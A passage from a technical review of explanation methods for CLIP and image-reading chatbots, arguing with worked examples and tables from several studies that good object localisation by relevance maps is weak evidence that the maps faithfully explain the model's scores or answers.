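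CLIP still chose the right name out of 1,000 for 52.2% of the COVAR images with new backgrounds, so in many photographs the object is enough. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats the object's presence as one of several factors behind a high CLIP score. The score often depends on the object, but we can't assume that it does for a particular image.

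### A perfect map that ignores CLIP

Suppose that the score does depend on the object. The map may still cover the object for some other reason.

A relevance map can localise an object well without being faithful to the model it is meant to explain. For example, a segmentation model trained on hand-drawn outlines might outline birds almost perfectly. If someone gave it a photograph and the text "a bird", then presented the outline as a relevance map for CLIP's score, the map would hit the bird in the pointing game, have an IoU close to 1 and put nearly all its energy on the object. Because the segmentation model has no connection with CLIP, the map would be the same if CLIP's weights were random.

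The bird picture with six patches shows what localisation scores miss here. Map P, which ranks the two bird patches first, has an IoU of 1. The imaginary model used earlier relies mostly on the water. A second model, with the effects of the bird and the water swapped, gives the full picture the same score of 0.28:

$$S=0.10+0.08\,B_1+0.06\,B_2+0.03\,W_1+0.01\,W_2$$

P has an IMD of 0.063 for the model that relies on the water and 0.130 for the model that relies on the bird, but its localisation scores are the same for both. A method that always outlines the bird will be right about the model that relies on the bird and wrong about the other, and no one can tell from a localisation test which of the two models the method is explaining.

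Real systems come close to this. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, combined several kinds of map for a ResNet-50 classifier. They gave the brightest and darkest points to SAM 2, a newer version of the Segment Anything Model, which produced object masks with a mean IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to a segmentation model trained on full annotations. They credit this result to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend the points, not to the quality of the original maps. Grad-CAM on its own covered only 50–60% of the object as SAM 2 outlined it. The final mask is therefore poor evidence about the classifier. ECLIP has a milder form of the same problem, since its advantage over reversing CLIP's map came from DINO.

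A map can also highlight the object without help from a second model. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared eight existing methods on a classifier of brain tumours. LayerCAM, a gradient method, had the best pointing score, with the peak of its map inside the tumour in 30.7% of the scans. They then replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, so that the network could no longer tell the tumours apart. LayerCAM's new maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old ones. The correlation fell to 0.27 for HiResCAM, which came second on pointing with 25.4%. LayerCAM evidently locates tumours using features from earlier layers, and what the classifier does with those features has little effect on the map.

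Reversing a map shows even more plainly that localisation can improve without any new information about the model. Li and colleagues report that, with CLIP's ResNet-50 on VOC 2012, reversal raised the IoU from 17.8% to 41.2% and changed the score contrast from −27.9% to 27.9%. Each map can be calculated from the other, so the reversed map contains nothing new about CLIP.

Reversal may still make a map more faithful, or less. If a test deletes and inserts every patch, reversing the order turns the insertion curve into the deletion curve and vice versa. With $R$ for the average IMD of a random order, it follows that

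$$\text{IMD}_{\text{reversed}}-R=-(\text{IMD}-R)$$

If a map has a higher IMD than a random order, reversing it makes its IMD lower than random by the same amount. In the model that relies on the water, reversing map Q raises its IoU at a threshold of 0.5 from 0 to 0.5, because the reversed map selects both bird patches along with the sky. Its IMD falls from 0.130 to −0.070, while a random order averages 0.03. The reversed map localises the bird better because it is wrong about which patches the model relies on.

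### Same weights, different computation

CLIP Surgery and similar methods are harder to judge than the segmentation model, because they do use CLIP's own weights. Researchers disagree about whether using those weights makes their maps explanations of CLIP.

Li and colleagues say they want to explain the original model. They copy all of its parameters and change only how the calculation uses them. In their view, methods that add models, layers or fine-tuning, including their own earlier method, ECLIP, "violate this goal".

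Zhao and colleagues argue that changing the architecture makes an explanation less interpretable, even when the encoder's parameters are frozen. They add that a similarity map may show features that are "not necessarily used in the final prediction", because the method does not trace the score back to them.

The disagreement comes down to whether an explanation of CLIP has to follow the computation that produced the score or only has to use the same weights. Two changes to the last layer of a vision transformer show how far these can come apart:

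- Change the key matrix, so that the class token attends to the water instead of the bird. The matching score will generally change. CLIP Surgery's map of patch similarities stays the same, because its path through this layer uses only the value vectors. (The step that subtracts similarities with other texts can alter the map slightly, since it uses the image's scores.)
- Change the final patch outputs, which CLIP discards. The plain similarity map could then outline the bird perfectly, with no change in the matching score.

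The usual reply is that these models are artificial. In the CLIP that people use, the last layer computes the discarded patch outputs and the class token from the same input tokens. If a bird patch's output resembles the text "a bird", the token that produced it probably contains information about the bird, and the class token had access to that token. The patch outputs are therefore informative about the score even though they don't contribute to it.

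This reply is partly right, because it gives a reason to expect some agreement between such a map and the score. But the class token may give the bird patch very little weight even though it has access to it. Vectors from shared layers can also point the wrong way, as the plain similarity map shows: it comes from the same tokens and tends to favour the background. The layer where the paths separate is important too, since the last four attention layers made most of the direct contribution to the class token in the large model that Gandelsman and colleagues studied.

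Better localisation doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. SCLIP found objects almost as well when a random matrix replaced CLIP's learned query and key matrices, so its success is weak evidence of where CLIP attended.

Li and colleagues and their critics may partly be answering different questions. CLIP Surgery shows that the original CLIP model's features contain enough information to locate a named object. Why CLIP gave a particular photograph a score of 0.28 is a separate question. A map from the modified model may answer it well, but showing this would require hiding parts of the image and recomputing the score with the *unmodified* model.

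### Maps that miss the object

Similarly, poor localisation does not show that a map is unfaithful. If CLIP recognises the water ouzel by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water rather than the bird.

A faithful map may also cover only part of the object. A classifier may recognise a bird from its belly alone, or an aeroplane from its wings, and a map that shows this will have a low IoU with the object's full outline. Somani and Prasad make this point about using explanation maps to train segmentation models. Segmentation needs the whole object, while a faithful map should leave out the parts that made no difference to the prediction.

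The cause of a poor localisation score can be hard to identify. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain scans, glioma and meningioma tumours were of similar size, but their method's maps had a median lift of 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas (an even map has a lift of 1). They suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue outside the annotated tumour. If so, the maps correctly highlight this tissue, which lowers their localisation score. They did not test this by hiding the surrounding tissue, so the maps may instead be worse for gliomas.

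*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger mismatch with a different classifier and set of scans. A ResNet-50 recognised pituitary tumours with 94.9% accuracy, but the peak of its Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. The classifier may in fact have used information from outside the tumour, since earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other information, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice of the scan.

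The deletion test seems to support this, but the insertion test doesn't. During deletion, where lower is better, the average probability of the correct class was 0.07 for pituitary tumours, 0.39 for gliomas and 0.69 for meningiomas. On insertion, where higher is better, pituitary tumours also had by far the lowest score, at 0.43. One explanation for both results is that the classifier stops predicting a pituitary tumour whenever much of the scan is missing, whichever part it is. The study doesn't include a random order of deletion, which would show whether the highlighted areas mattered more than others.

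In the same study, training the classifier to produce consistent maps when an image is flipped or cropped raised the overall pointing score from 27.2% to 36.0%. It did not clearly make the maps more faithful, because the insertion score improved but the deletion score got worse. The study used one dataset and one random seed.

### When localisation is good evidence

How much a hit on the object tells us depends on how often unfaithful maps hit it too. In terms of probabilities,

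$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{hit})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{hit})}=\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{unfaithful})}$$

Hitting the object is weak evidence that a map is faithful if unfaithful maps hit it almost as often. Suppose that a map is as likely to be faithful as not, and that on ordinary photographs faithful maps hit the object 80% of the time and unfaithful ones 70%. A hit then raises the probability that the map is faithful from 50% to only 53%. The 70% figure is realistic for PASCAL VOC 2007, where always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%. If faithful maps instead hit the target 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 10%, a hit raises the probability to 90%. A useful test therefore needs a target that the model is known to use and that an unfaithful map would probably miss.

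#### Planted cues

Written words are a convenient cue to plant because CLIP often classifies an image by the written word instead of the object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading labels lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

A researcher could test a map this way by writing "pizza" on a photograph of a dog and computing the score for "pizza" with and without the written word. If adding the word raises the score from 0.18 to 0.27, a faithful map for "pizza" should highlight the word. The segmentation model from the thought experiment would fail this test because the photograph contains no pizza to outline.

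*Dyslexify* (2025) builds images of this kind by writing a wrong category name at a random place in each photograph, so maps that favour the centre have no advantage. In every model tested, a simple classifier could predict the written category from the final class token with more than 99% accuracy. The information therefore reaches the token from which CLIP computes its image vector, but the label may not have changed the score for a given text, so the comparison with and without the label is still necessary.

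Letters also have sharp edges, so a map that works like an edge detector would highlight any text. A meaningless string in the same typeface can serve as a control, and the map for "pizza" should highlight it much less than it does the real word. Passing this test shows only that a method can detect one unusually strong cue. The method may do worse with the weaker and more scattered evidence in ordinary photographs.

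#### Composite images

Baniecki and colleagues use composites of four photographs, in which the target for "bird" would be the whole quarter containing the bird and its surroundings. A method is therefore not penalised for highlighting the water around the bird, and a map that always favours the centre of the composite gains no advantage. This makes a composite a fairer test than an outline of the bird when the model may be using context.

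The target is still an assumption about the model, which may respond to the word "bird" partly because of something in another quarter, so Baniecki and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks. A separate image classifier applied to each quarter would also pass the test, even though it uses no information from CLIP.

Using the test to compare models raises a further problem. With FIxLIP and the same patch size, SigLIP 2 scored between 0.89 and 0.90, and CLIP between 0.81 and 0.85. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that interactions explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than they explain CLIP. But SigLIP 2 may just connect words with the right objects more reliably. Equally faithful explanations of the two models would then get different scores. Blanking out each quarter in turn and recomputing the score for each word would help to distinguish these possibilities.

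#### Edits that show what is decisive

Ordinary photographs can also be used to test faithfulness if someone first establishes what the score depends on, by removing the object in one edit and replacing the background in another. Suppose the score for "a bird" is 0.28 on the original photograph, 0.15 without the bird, and 0.27 when a plain wall replaces the lake. The score then depends mainly on the bird, so a map that highlights the lake is wrong.

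COVAR contains half of this experiment, since it changes backgrounds but doesn't remove objects. Its results suggest that chimpanzees would be a reasonable choice for a localisation test, because CLIP recognises them almost equally well against any background, and that water ouzels would be a poor one. Researchers should still choose image by image, using the score for the text that the map explains.

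If the test includes only photographs in which the score depends on the object, the segmentation model would pass on all of them. The test therefore also needs images in which the score depends on something else, such as the label on the dog or the water around the ouzel. If an explanation method highlights the bird when the score depends on the bird, and the water when it depends on the water, the method can't merely be locating the bird.

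## Localisation and faithfulness measured on the same methods

A few studies score the same methods on both localisation and faithfulness, so we can check whether methods that do well on one also do well on the other. In the broadest comparison for CLIP, Zhao and colleagues tested eight methods on ViT-B/16. They measured localisation on ImageNet-S and faithfulness with IMD, computed once from CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and once from how often CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first for a caption.

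### Eight methods on one model

| Method | Pointing game | IoU | IMD, ImageNet | IMD, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.287 | 0.137 | 0.033 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.347 | 0.070 | −0.037 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| GAME | 0.471 | 0.089 | 0.025 | −0.017 |
| M2IB | 0.264 | 0.147 | −0.028 | −0.033 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.125 | −0.074 | −0.069 |
| Rollout | 0.138 | 0.011 | −0.128 | −0.065 |
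| Raw attention | 0.122 | 0.001 | −0.134 | −0.046 |

Rollout combines the attention maps of all layers, and GAME also uses gradients of the score. A negative IMD doesn't necessarily mean that a method did worse than a random order, because this test stops when half the image is gone.

Localisation and faithfulness scores largely agree in Zhao and colleagues' results, although they describe their localisation tests as "mainly a rationalization of the CLIP prediction" rather than a measure of faithfulness. The Spearman correlations below are not from the paper. They compare rankings of the eight methods by their published averages. The last column uses a further COCO test, in which CLIP has to find the right caption for a photograph.

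| Measured on ImageNet | IMD, ImageNet | IMD, COCO images | IMD, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average precision | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| IoU | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Energy | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| IMD | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

On ImageNet, the pointing game and IMD rank the methods in almost the same order, with only GAME and MaskCLIP swapped. This suggests that CLIP's ImageNet classifications depend mostly on the labelled object. If they depended mainly on backgrounds, removing the object first would not lower accuracy so quickly.

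The correlations are lower on COCO, but localisation only partly explains the drop. The bottom row shows that IMD on ImageNet is itself a mediocre predictor of IMD on COCO, and the pointing game predicts it almost as well. Zhao and colleagues measured localisation only on ImageNet-S, so we can't tell from their results how well localisation on COCO would have predicted faithfulness there.

With only eight methods, high correlations can also arise by chance. Two unrelated rankings of eight items reach a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and at least 0.52 about one time in five. Some of the agreement comes from raw attention and Rollout, which ignore the text and score badly on nearly every measure. Without these two methods, the correlations with ImageNet IMD are 0.94 for the pointing game and 0.77 for IoU. The correlations with IMD for COCO image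 retrieval are 0.60 for the pointing game and 0.20 for IoU.

CCI would be a useful ninth row, since its scores give an IMD of 0.237 on ImageNet and 0.116 for finding COCO images. But Agarwal and colleagues compare methods only on deletion and insertion, so their results don't show whether CCI's maps are also better localised.

### Why CLIP Surgery is an exception

CLIP Surgery has the highest IoU in the table, but its IMD on ImageNet is about half that of Grad-ECLIP (0.070 against 0.137). Nearly all of the difference comes from deletion, where lower scores are better. CLIP Surgery scores 0.312 on deletion and Grad-ECLIP scores 0.246, while their insertion scores are almost the same (0.383 and 0.384).

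Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery's flat maps, whose flatness keeps the deletion test from removing the object's most important pixels first but doesn't lower IoU.

Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though, since a poor order within the object should slow down insertion as well. CLIP Surgery's bright spots outside the object may explain why deletion is worse. Suppose that an object covers ten patches and CLIP recognises it from any two of them. One map ranks all ten first. Another ranks eight first, then ten background patches, then the last two. With either map, CLIP recognises the object after two steps of insertion. In deletion, CLIP stops recognising it after nine steps with the first map but only after 19 with the second, because two patches of the object remain until the background patches are gone.

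On COCO, CLIP Surgery also scores worse than MaskCLIP on faithfulness, although it scores better on both localisation metrics. Their insertion scores are again equal (0.142), but CLIP Surgery's deletion score is 0.179 and MaskCLIP's is 0.132, where lower is better. Even raw attention has a better deletion score than CLIP Surgery, at 0.171.

Grad-ECLIP shows a similar conflict between IoU and faithfulness. Removing its softened attention weights raises IoU but lowers IMD, from 0.033 to 0.001 on COCO image retrieval. The pointing score also falls, so here it indicates faithfulness better than IoU does.

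### The choice of metric

Average precision and the pointing game may agree better with IMD because all three depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that ranks pixels correctly but has weak contrast can score well on these metrics but poorly on energy or on IoU at a fixed threshold.

*LeGrad* tested several methods on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, including the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues, which it calls TextSpan. To measure faithfulness, it removed up to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant, and averaged the model's accuracy for each order. The last column shows the least-relevant-first average minus the most-relevant-first average, a score similar to IMD.

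| Method | Average precision | IoU at 0.5 | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 81.4% | 40.3% | 38.6 |
| LeGrad | 82.5% | 58.7% | 38.3 |
| CheferCAM | 78.3% | 47.5% | 31.6 |
| Raw attention | 76.1% | 43.8% | 26.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3% | 44.5% | 22.4 |
| Rollout | 74.5% | 40.6% | 21.3 |

The localisation results come from ImageNet photographs with outlines. Across the six methods, the removal score has a rank correlation of 0.89 with average precision but only 0.09 with IoU. TextSpan causes most of this difference. It has the lowest IoU of the six and the highest removal score, and its average precision is almost as high as LeGrad's. Its maps evidently rank the pixels well but have values that don't suit a threshold of 0.5.

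The gap is even wider on OpenImages V7, where the paper measured an IoU of 9.4% for TextSpan and 48.4% for LeGrad at the same threshold. Without the average precision, TextSpan would look like a faithful method with very poor localisation.

Of the six methods tested with SigLIP, Grad-CAM had the second-best localisation on OpenImages (7.0%) but the second-worst removal score (10.9). Rollout's localisation score was only 0.07%, but its removal score was 22.1, about twice Grad-CAM's. LeGrad was best on both measures. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.31, again with a fixed threshold.

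In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues tested nine method settings on Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text. For correct detections on COCO, insertion minus deletion has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the pointing game and 0.66 with energy. Some agreement is expected because a detector's output, unlike CLIP's matching score, includes the object's location.

The choice of faithfulness metric matters at least as much. Gu and colleagues also scored eight methods on CLIP's ViT-L/14 with μ-fidelity, which hides random regions and correlates the change in output with the map's values for those regions. Plain gradients had one of the highest scores (0.188), ahead of greedy search (0.174) and Grad-ECLIP (0.160). But plain gradients scored only 0.440 on insertion, compared with 0.824 for greedy search and 0.649 for Grad-ECLIP. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation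 between μ-fidelity and insertion minus deletion is −0.52. The μ-fidelity scores all fall between 0.15 and 0.19, so their order may not be very reliable. Still, a localisation metric that agreed well with one of these tests would probably disagree with the other.

### Better localisation from a less exact map

With methods for ordinary classifiers, a designer can improve localisation by making the explanation map follow the model less closely. HiResCAM multiplies each internal feature by its gradient at every location. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues first reduce the gradients to their few strongest spatial patterns, and they prove that the possible error in predicting small changes in the class score grows with the part of the gradients they discard.

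That part is large, since the strongest pattern contains only 30–35% of the gradients' energy (the sum of their squares), and the five strongest contain 63–69%. Localisation still improves. When both methods used a single layer on brain scans, the median lift was 2.19 with the reduced gradients and 2.02 with HiResCAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy about the score for spatial concentration.

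Giving up faithfulness does not always improve localisation. Grad-CAM, which averages each gradient over the whole image, follows the score less closely than HiResCAM and also localises worse, with a lift of 1.65.

### XCLIP and FIxLIP

The methods compared so far produce one map for the whole text. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) introduced a method, now known as XCLIP, that assigns a value to each pair of image patch and word. The paper tested XCLIP for both localisation and faithfulness, using COCO and OpenAI's ViT-B/16. In the pointing game, which measures localisation, each method had to find the object that certain words in the caption referred to. The deletion and insertion tests, which measure faithfulness, removed or added image patches and left the caption unchanged.

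| Method | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCLIP | 79.0% | 16.3 | 24.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Similarity map, hidden layer | 38.1% | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Similarity map, output layer | 21.4% | 24.0 | 16.2 |
| Random order | – | 20.5 | 20.5 |

XCLIP was best on every measure, and the similarity map from the output layer was worst. Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method, found the object more than half the time, but was slightly worse than a random patch order on deletion and no better on insertion. InteractionLIME found the object much less often, but was at least slightly better than random on both. A method can therefore locate objects in CLIP fairly well even when its patch ranking contains almost no information about the score.

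Baniecki and colleagues later compared XCLIP with their own method, FIxLIP, on CLIP's ViT-B/32. They tested localisation on composites of four photographs. With all four objects named, XCLIP scored 0.92 and the versions of FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86. With only one object named, XCLIP scored 0.73 and FIxLIP between 0.78 and 0.83. FIxLIP also did better on the faithfulness tests, insertion and deletion, which in this study hid both patches and words.

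Baniecki and colleagues suggest that XCLIP ranks the parts badly because it leaves out the effects of single patches and words, as well as interactions within the image or within the caption. XCLIP's formula shows how these effects disappear. For an image $I$ and a text $T$, with a black image $I_0$ and a blank text $T_0$ for comparison, the values of all the pairs add up to

$$S(I,T)-S(I_0,T)-S(I,T_0)+S(I_0,T_0)$$

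This equals the matching score only if the three comparison scores are zero. If the four scores are, in order, 0.28, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.17, XCLIP distributes only 0.07 among the pairs. Suppose a watermark lowers the score by 0.03 whatever the text. It lowers $S(I,T)$ and $S(I,T_0)$ equally, so its effect cancels out and XCLIP gives it a value of zero, although hiding it would raise the score.

The composite test counts only pairs of patches and words, which are what XCLIP estimates. Unlike insertion and deletion, it does not penalise a method for missing the watermark.

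Even so, Baniecki and colleagues call the pointing game an evaluation of faithfulness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which studies explanations of ordinary image classifiers, also includes agreement with boxes and object masks in its evidence for "improved faithfulness".

The label matters when Baniecki and colleagues compare encoders. They favour SigLIP 2 over CLIP and conclude from the composite test that small models generally allow more faithful explanations than large ones. With base-sized models and 16-pixel patches, FIxLIP scored 0.86–0.88 for SigLIP 2, 0.80–0.84 for the original SigLIP and 0.81–0.82 for CLIP. With large models, SigLIP 2 lost its advantage over the original SigLIP, as FIxLIP scored 0.80–0.85 for SigLIP 2 and 0.81–0.85 for SigLIP.

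Differences in these scores may come partly from how accurately FIxLIP estimates the pairs, not only from how well the encoders connect words with objects. Baniecki and colleagues report that FIxLIP becomes less faithful as the number of input parts grows, and the large models divide the image into 256 patches, compared with 49 for ViT-B/32.

### When the text names something else

Tests such as ImageNet-S score maps of an object that is in the picture, and most pictures have one main object. A method that always highlighted the most prominent object would therefore do well. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, point out that many maps highlight a dog when the text is "cat", and call this a hallucination in the explanation.

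They trace it to the similarity between text vectors. Among the names of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. If the vectors have length one and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the vector for "cat" splits into a part along "dog" and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

$$t_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\;t_{\text{dog}}+r$$

If a map method is linear in the text vector, its map for "cat" therefore contains the map for "dog" multiplied by $\cos\theta$. Bilgiç and colleagues remove the parts that a text shares with other names before computing the map.

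However, the matching score is also linear in the text vector, so it splits in the same way:

$$S(I,\text{cat})=\cos\theta\;S(I,\text{dog})+\frac{F_I\cdot r}{\|F_I\|}$$

If $\cos\theta$ is 0.8 and the photograph scores 0.28 for "dog", the shared part contributes 0.224 to the score for "cat". A map for "cat" that highlights the dog may therefore be faithful, since the dog raises that score. Removing the shared part helps to explain what would distinguish a cat from a dog, but the resulting map no longer explains the original score. A localisation test that rewards blank maps for absent objects would still favour the map with the shared part removed.

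### From averages to single images

Correlations between methods don't show whether a hit on the object makes an individual map more trustworthy. Suppose method A hits the object in 90% of images and has an IMD of 0.14 whether it hits or misses, while method B hits it in 40% and has an IMD of 0.05 either way. Method A is both better localised and more faithful, but within either method, knowing that a map hits the object doesn't help predict how faithful that map is.

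*ICE* (2026) measured the relationship for single examples, but with language models instead of CLIP. It used e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which people have marked the words that justify the correct answer. For each example, it compared the explanation's faithfulness score to its overlap (IoU) with the marked words. Across three language models and two explanation methods, the correlations were between −0.018 and 0.033, and none was statistically significant.

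With 351 to 493 examples per comparison, a true correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely, although noise in the faithfulness scores could hide a stronger relationship. The result may also differ for images, since the object often provides most of the evidence for its own name. Researchers could test this by correlating each image's pointing or average-precision result with its IMD, separately for each CLIP method. They already compute maps and scores of this kind for their averages.

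## Models that answer in words

Chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, take an image and a question and write an answer. They have no matching score. Their output is a probability for each possible next word, which depends on the image $I$, the question $q$ and the words already written:

$$p(y_t\mid I,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A relevance map therefore has to explain a particular word or answer, and sometimes the image contributes little to it. After "a bird on the", for example, a model may write "water" mainly because the phrase often ends that way. A map that outlined the water perfectly would then be misleading, because it would suggest that the word came mainly from the image.

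### How the image reaches the answer

In LLaVA-1.5, CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. A small two-layer network converts each token into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors along with the question and attends to them as it writes its answer. The answer therefore depends on CLIP's patch tokens, whereas CLIP's own score depends on the class token.

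The language model's last layer also updates every image token, but the next word depends only on that layer's output at the latest text position. These updates to the image tokens therefore have no effect on the answer, like the patch outputs that CLIP discards.

Four things can serve as a map:

- An attention map shows how much weight the answer position gives to each image token, usually averaged over many heads.
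- A head-selection map uses only a few heads that are good at finding objects or important for the answer.
- A token-activation map passes each image token through the matrix that the model uses to choose words, and shows how strongly each position suggests "bird". This technique is known as the logit lens.
- The model can also point, by writing the coordinates of the object as text. This is a second answer, not a record of how the model produced the first.

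The attention maps of these models also have sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied ten models and found that the keys of the image tokens that act as sinks point in the same direction as the key of a sink in the text. After the sinks are removed, the peak of the attention map often lands on the object in the question.

Selecting heads is another way to get a cleaner map. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small set of heads reliably located the object a text referred to. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), 20 heads accounted for most of the attention to the object, and when the researchers masked them, the model drew its box in the wrong place. These heads evidently matter for locating objects, but they may matter less for other answers.

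### Heads that find objects and heads that affect words

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, compared these two properties directly. Their method ranks heads by how much a word's score would fall if the head could not attend to the image. Testing every head for every word would take too long, so they estimate the fall from gradients. With $A_j$ for the head's attention to token $j$, and $G_j$ for the rate at which the word's score changes with that attention, blocking a set of image tokens $R$ lowers the score by about

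$$\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

Here $\bar G$ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients over all tokens, including text. Blocking a token moves its attention weight to the other tokens, and subtracting $\bar G$ and dividing by the remaining attention accounts for this shift. WISH counts only image tokens that raise the word's score.

The researchers then blocked the selected heads' attention to the image and measured the drop in the word's log-probability. They repeated this with the same number of heads chosen by how well their maps fitted the object's annotated outline. Averaged over six models, the outline-based heads had at most 37% of the effect of WISH's heads. WISH's heads were likely to have the larger effect, since WISH selects heads by an estimate of nearly the same quantity. But the test shows that a head can map the object well without adding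 much to the probability of the object's name.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a similar separation between naming and locating. They ran LLaVA and another chatbot, InternVL-3.5, on pairs of images, one with an object and one with the object painted out. They then copied the activity of one head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. The ten most important heads for naming an object and the ten most important for drawing its box had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

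Turning off the naming heads also made the boxes much worse, apparently because the model has to identify the object before it can locate it. But much of the computation for locating a bird happens in heads that contribute little to naming it, so an accurate box doesn't show what the name depended on.

Wahba and colleagues also scored whole maps from seven methods on localisation and deletion, using PASCAL VOC. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated here from their published averages, ranges from 0.25 for GLM-4.6V to 0.96 for LLaVA-OneVision-2. On GLM-4.6V, the token-activation method TAM had the second-best IoU but the worst deletion and insertion scores. TAM builds its maps from the final image tokens, which the model does not use to produce its answer.

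### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (2026) takes a different approach and needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips. It shows the model each strip separately and asks whether the thing in the query is present, then records the probability of "yes". The value of the cell where row $i$ meets column $j$ is

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

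An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, one for each row and column. Occlusion, which hides one cell at a time, takes 65 runs for the same grid. The row-and-column map can be wrong when the query matches two objects. If one bird is at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also highlights the empty top-right and bottom-left corners, because their rows and columns each contain a bird.

The researchers tested the maps in two ways. In the agreement test, they asked the model to point at the object and checked whether the map was high there. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell the model pointed at above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, they took questions that the model had answered correctly, greyed out the map's eight highest cells (12.5% of the image) and asked the questions again. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. RefCOCOg contains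 descriptions of objects, TextVQA has questions about writing in images, and GQA has questions about objects and their relations.

| Map | Agreement, RefCOCOg (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.85 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention with gradients | 0.66 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
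| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

AnswerMap's 0.85 comes from combining a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 grid. The 8 × 8 grid used for deletion scored 0.82.

The first test is close to a localisation test, although the paper presents both tests as measures of faithfulness. On RefCOCOg, the model's points fell inside the annotated object 94.5% of the time, so a map that matches the points will usually match the annotation too.

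Attention did worse than chance on the agreement test, yet deleting its top region changed more than twice as many TextVQA answers as deleting a random one. Both results can hold because a few sinks can push the right cell down the ranking in most images, while the eight highest cells still include the relevant text in some of them. The tests also used different questions, and on GQA attention did no better than a random region. The best attention layer of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.63 on agreement, so attention does not always fail that test.

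AnswerMap's advantage on deletion also shrinks with larger models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, deleting what AnswerMap highlighted changed 51.1% of the TextVQA answers, compared with 50.3% for occlusion, so its main benefit there is that it needs fewer runs.

#### Do the strips explain the original answer?

The model answers the strip questions separately, from different images. If it recognises a bird in an isolated strip, that strip is sufficient for a "yes", but the original answer may have depended on how several strips fit together or on the wording of the question. In the TextVQA test, the query is itself a question, such as what number is on a shirt, so the model has to say whether that question is present in the strip.

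According to the paper, the method guarantees reliance on the image. The map does rely on the image, because identical strips get identical answers, and a blank image produced a completely flat map. But the method does not guarantee that the original answer relied on the image.

The deletion test provides the link to the original answer because it repeats the original question. But part of its effect is hard to interpret. Among questions that the model still answered the same way with the whole image deleted, deleting only AnswerMap's region changed 22.0% of answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. The model could give these answers without that region, so the partly covered image may have suggested a wrong answer instead of merely removing evidence for the right one.

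When the model wrongly said that an object was in the picture, deleting AnswerMap's region changed the answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a random region. The maps therefore identified parts of the image that contributed to the mistake, although a localisation test can't score them because there is no object to find.

### Attention and correct answers

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, found almost no correlation between how concentrated a model's attention is and whether its answer is correct, although people may trust an answer more when the attention map is concentrated on one spot. For three models, they counted the separate clusters in the attention map and measured how widely attention was spread. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for the spread.

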